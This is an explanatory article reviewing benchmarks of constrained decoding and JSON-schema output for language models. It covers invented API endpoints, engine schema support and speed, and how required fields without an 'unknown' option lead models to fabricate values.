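The main test has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of the Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack APIs. One task is to save a specific Asana project as a template. Maninger and colleagues compared constrained decoding with retrieval, which searches the API description for the five endpoints that best match the task and adds them to the prompt. The table gives averages, calculated from the published scores, for the 16 open models that could write runnable requests without help and also have results for constrained decoding.

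| Method | Request runs | Invented endpoint | Real but wrong endpoint | Right endpoint | Whole request right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 92% | 31% | 22% | 38% | 12% |
| Retrieval | 85% | 6% | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| Mask | 81% | 0% | 36% | 45% | 32% |

The mask necessarily eliminated invented endpoints, but most were replaced by real endpoints that were wrong for the task or by requests that didn't run. Retrieval was far better at finding the right endpoint. Code Llama 70B, the strongest open model without help, chose the right endpoint 59 percent of the time unaided, 57 percent with the mask and 88 percent with retrieval.

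The mask still produced more fully correct requests because it helped with the parameters. When a model got the endpoint right, the rest of the request was also right about 71 percent of the time with the mask, compared with 28 percent with retrieval and 32 percent with neither. In a second test, which supplied the endpoint in advance, the mask raised average accuracy from 26 to 57 percent, while retrieval made almost no difference. Models given retrieved descriptions tended to add optional parameters that the task didn't call for. One was Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that appears in the description of every Asana endpoint.

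Combining the two methods gave the best single result on complete requests, 67 percent for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. But when the endpoint was already given, the combination did worse on average than the mask alone, again because of unnecessary parameters.

The mask can't prevent some errors. It checks the type of a value but not its range, and it can't use a limit that appears only in the prose of the API description, such as a maximum page size of 250 in Google Calendar. If the model passes a variable, the mask can't check what the variable contains. The mask also caused some failures. Of Code Llama 70B's 395 masked requests, 38 were incomplete, 34 failed when run and 3 timed out, whereas all of its unmasked requests ran.

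Maninger and colleagues also built 28 tasks from code on GitHub. Without help, the models did much better on these than on the earlier tasks, probably because the GitHub tasks involve common uses of popular APIs. The mask raised average accuracy here too, but it lowered accuracy on complete requests for 6 of 23 models. With so few tasks, a single request changes a model's accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may invent fewer endpoints.

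### JSONSchemaBench: do engines support real schemas?

The API study applied the masks with its own slow prototype, whereas developers normally give a JSON schema to a general engine. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,558 real schemas for testing such engines, from sources including function definitions, GitHub projects, the server-management system Kubernetes and the *Washington Post*.

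An engine can accept a schema without enforcing it properly, so the researchers counted a schema as covered only if the engine accepted it and the output complied. In the table, medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and hard ones have 100 to 500. The open-source engines and the unconstrained baseline used Llama 3.2 1B. OpenAI's service used its own model, so its scores aren't directly comparable to the others.

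| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

Outlines did worse than no constraint on the larger schemas, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. OpenAI scored low because its service rejected most of the GitHub schemas, but when it accepted one, the output complied at least 92 percent of the time. Google's Gemini service was similarly selective. Geng and colleagues conclude that the two companies supported only the features they could enforce reliably. These figures date from early 2025 and don't describe the current services.

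The researchers also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let through illegal output in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 but let through illegal output in only 1. A developer may prefer a compile failure because it produces an error message, whereas an engine that lets through illegal output gives no warning.

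Constrained decoding can be faster or slower than unconstrained generation, depending on the software. On function calls, Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 milliseconds per token without a constraint, 6 with Guidance and 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it inserts text that the schema fully determines, such as field names, without running the model for each token. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

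Geng and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on three reasoning tasks. The model wrote its reasoning in one JSON field and its answer in another.

| Engine | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

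No engine lowered accuracy, and the largest gain was 3.7 points. The engines enforced the same rules, but their scores differed by 2 to 3 points on each task, so implementation details matter about as much as the constraint itself. Guidance's developers host the benchmark, and their engine ranked first on most measures.

### Engines in 2026

Constraints slow generation less in newer engines. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested version 0.23 of vLLM, widely used software for running models on servers. Its author expected JSON constraints to slow generation by a factor of at least 2, but the measured factor was 1.05 to 1.27.

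Constrained decoding is harder for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, because each request may offer a different set of tools and an engine can't prepare one grammar and keep reusing it. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores the masks for parts of a grammar and reuses them wherever the same part appears. It turns the mask on when the model writes a tag that names a tool, and off after the arguments. Preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the original XGrammar. Complete responses took at most 6 percent longer than without a constraint.

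Their test of function calling also shows where the gain in accuracy comes from. The fourth column in the table shows the share of correct calls divided by the share of valid calls.

| Model | Valid calls, no mask | Right calls, no mask | Right among valid calls, no mask | Right calls, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 6% | 28% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 33% | 81% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 89% | 81% |
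| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 46% | 88% | 86% |

With the mask, every call was valid, and the share of correct calls rose by 21 to 45 percentage points. But for the three larger models, a valid call was slightly less likely to be correct with the mask than without it. Some calls that would have failed on format became valid with the mask, and these were correct somewhat less often than the rest.

Results for data extraction also differ between structure and content. In *STAGE* (2026), a grammar raised Qwen3-4B's score for structure from 92.1 to 95.2 percent, while the accuracy of the values fell from 69.1 to 66.9 percent. The comparison left out 53 of 851 schemas because XGrammar didn't support some of their rules, such as a ban on duplicate list items. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar built from the specific schema worked better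 than a general JSON grammar, which worked better than no constraint.

Companies that run models describe their guarantees in terms of structure. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports that vLLM 0.31 lets newer Kimi and DeepSeek models reach 100 percent "schema accuracy" in tool calls. That measure, like OpenAI's 2024 guarantee, covers the fields and their types but not whether the values are correct.

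### Required fields with no way to say "unknown"

A schema can also make a wrong answer unavoidable. Suppose a company records public reaction to a post using a schema that requires a "sentiment" field with the value "positive", "negative" or "mixed". The input gives the number of replies but not their text. Each value is a single token, and the figures in this example are invented.

| Value | Original probability | Mask without "unknown" | Mask with "unknown" |
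|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| mixed | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| positive | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model gives "unknown" a probability of 90 percent, but the first mask blocks it, so the most likely output becomes "mixed". Software that receives the object can't distinguish this answer from one based on evidence. The tokens allowed at that step have a total probability of only 10 percent, which could serve as a warning if the decoder recorded it.

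*SO-Bench* (2025), a test of data extraction from images, specifies what models should write in a required field when the information is missing. A string gets a placeholder of hash signs, which is easy to spot. A field with a fixed list of values gets the schema's default or, if there is none, the first value on the list, so the sentiment in the example above would be "positive".

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent such answers. One set of inputs was social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. Thirteen models answered the same question as free text, as JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, and as JSON with required fields and no such option. The prompt described the JSON format, but no decoding mask enforced it. The table shows how often six of the models made up a reaction.

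| Model | Free text | JSON with the option | JSON without the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 results are the clearest evidence that a required field can cause fabrication and that an "unknown" option can prevent it. Haiku and Opus mostly avoided fabrication in the last condition by breaking the schema and writing in prose that the evidence was missing, a response that a strict mask would have blocked.

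The nine open models already invented a reaction in 65 to 100 percent of their free-text answers, so the format can explain only a small part of their failures. Adding the "unknown" option barely helped most of them. Usman then enforced the schema with a mask for five open models. They invented an answer in 98 to 100 percent of trials without the option and in every trial with it. This shows that allowing "unknown" doesn't help if the model gives it a low probability. The five didn't include GPT-5.5, which normally admits ignorance, so this test doesn't show how a mask would affect such a model.

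The type of field also affected whether GPT-5.5 invented a value. In a second set of inputs, it had to summarize customer calls that had no transcript. When the fields were required, it invented the customer's sentiment, which had to come from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It never invented the required quotation, because that was a text field where it could write "no quote available". When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they were cautious in the other trials because evidence was missing.

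Telling models not to infer sentiment was less reliable than changing the schema. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction reduced invention in free text from 39 to 4 percent. With required fields, it had no effect on four of six models, though it stopped Phi-4 from inventing anything. Usman tested only two settings, both with artificial inputs, so the percentages may not hold for real documents.

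Extraction benchmarks have begun to count these errors separately. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) distinguishes omissions, where the model misses a value in the document, from hallucinations, where it supplies a value that the document lacks. An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (July 2026), gives credit for correctly leaving a field empty and penalizes an invented value in both precision and recall. Without such scoring, a model that always guesses can look better than one that leaves fields blank.

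### Valid fields, wrong values and several steps

Even when the document contains the answer, a valid object often has errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The texts included Wikipedia passages, meeting transcripts and text extracted from scanned documents. The best models got 83.0 percent of values right on the passages, 67.2 percent on the scans and 23.7 percent on the transcripts. Across all three, 99.3 percent of GPT-5.4's responses followed the schema, but only 79.8 percent of its values were right. The benchmark gives no credit for values in invalid responses, so a mask that left the valid responses unchanged could have raised the share of correct values by at most about 0.7 points. Some of the errors are harmless, since the scoring requires an exact match and marks "United States" wrong where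 the reference has "American".

Tests like these are good evidence about invented names and missing fields, because a program can compare each name with a list and check that each required field is present. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning. Each API task calls for a single request, whereas a longer job might require one request to find a customer's account number and another to issue a refund. If the model copied the wrong customer's number into the second request, both requests would still follow the required format.

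One question in the Structured Output Benchmark, whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality, does take more than one step. The schema requires each director's nationality, a true-or-false answer and an explanation. An object that lists Ashby as American, Ippolito as Italian and the answer as "true" would satisfy the schema despite contradicting itself. The schema also puts the explanation after the answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in JSON mode when Tam and colleagues tested it on Last Letter.
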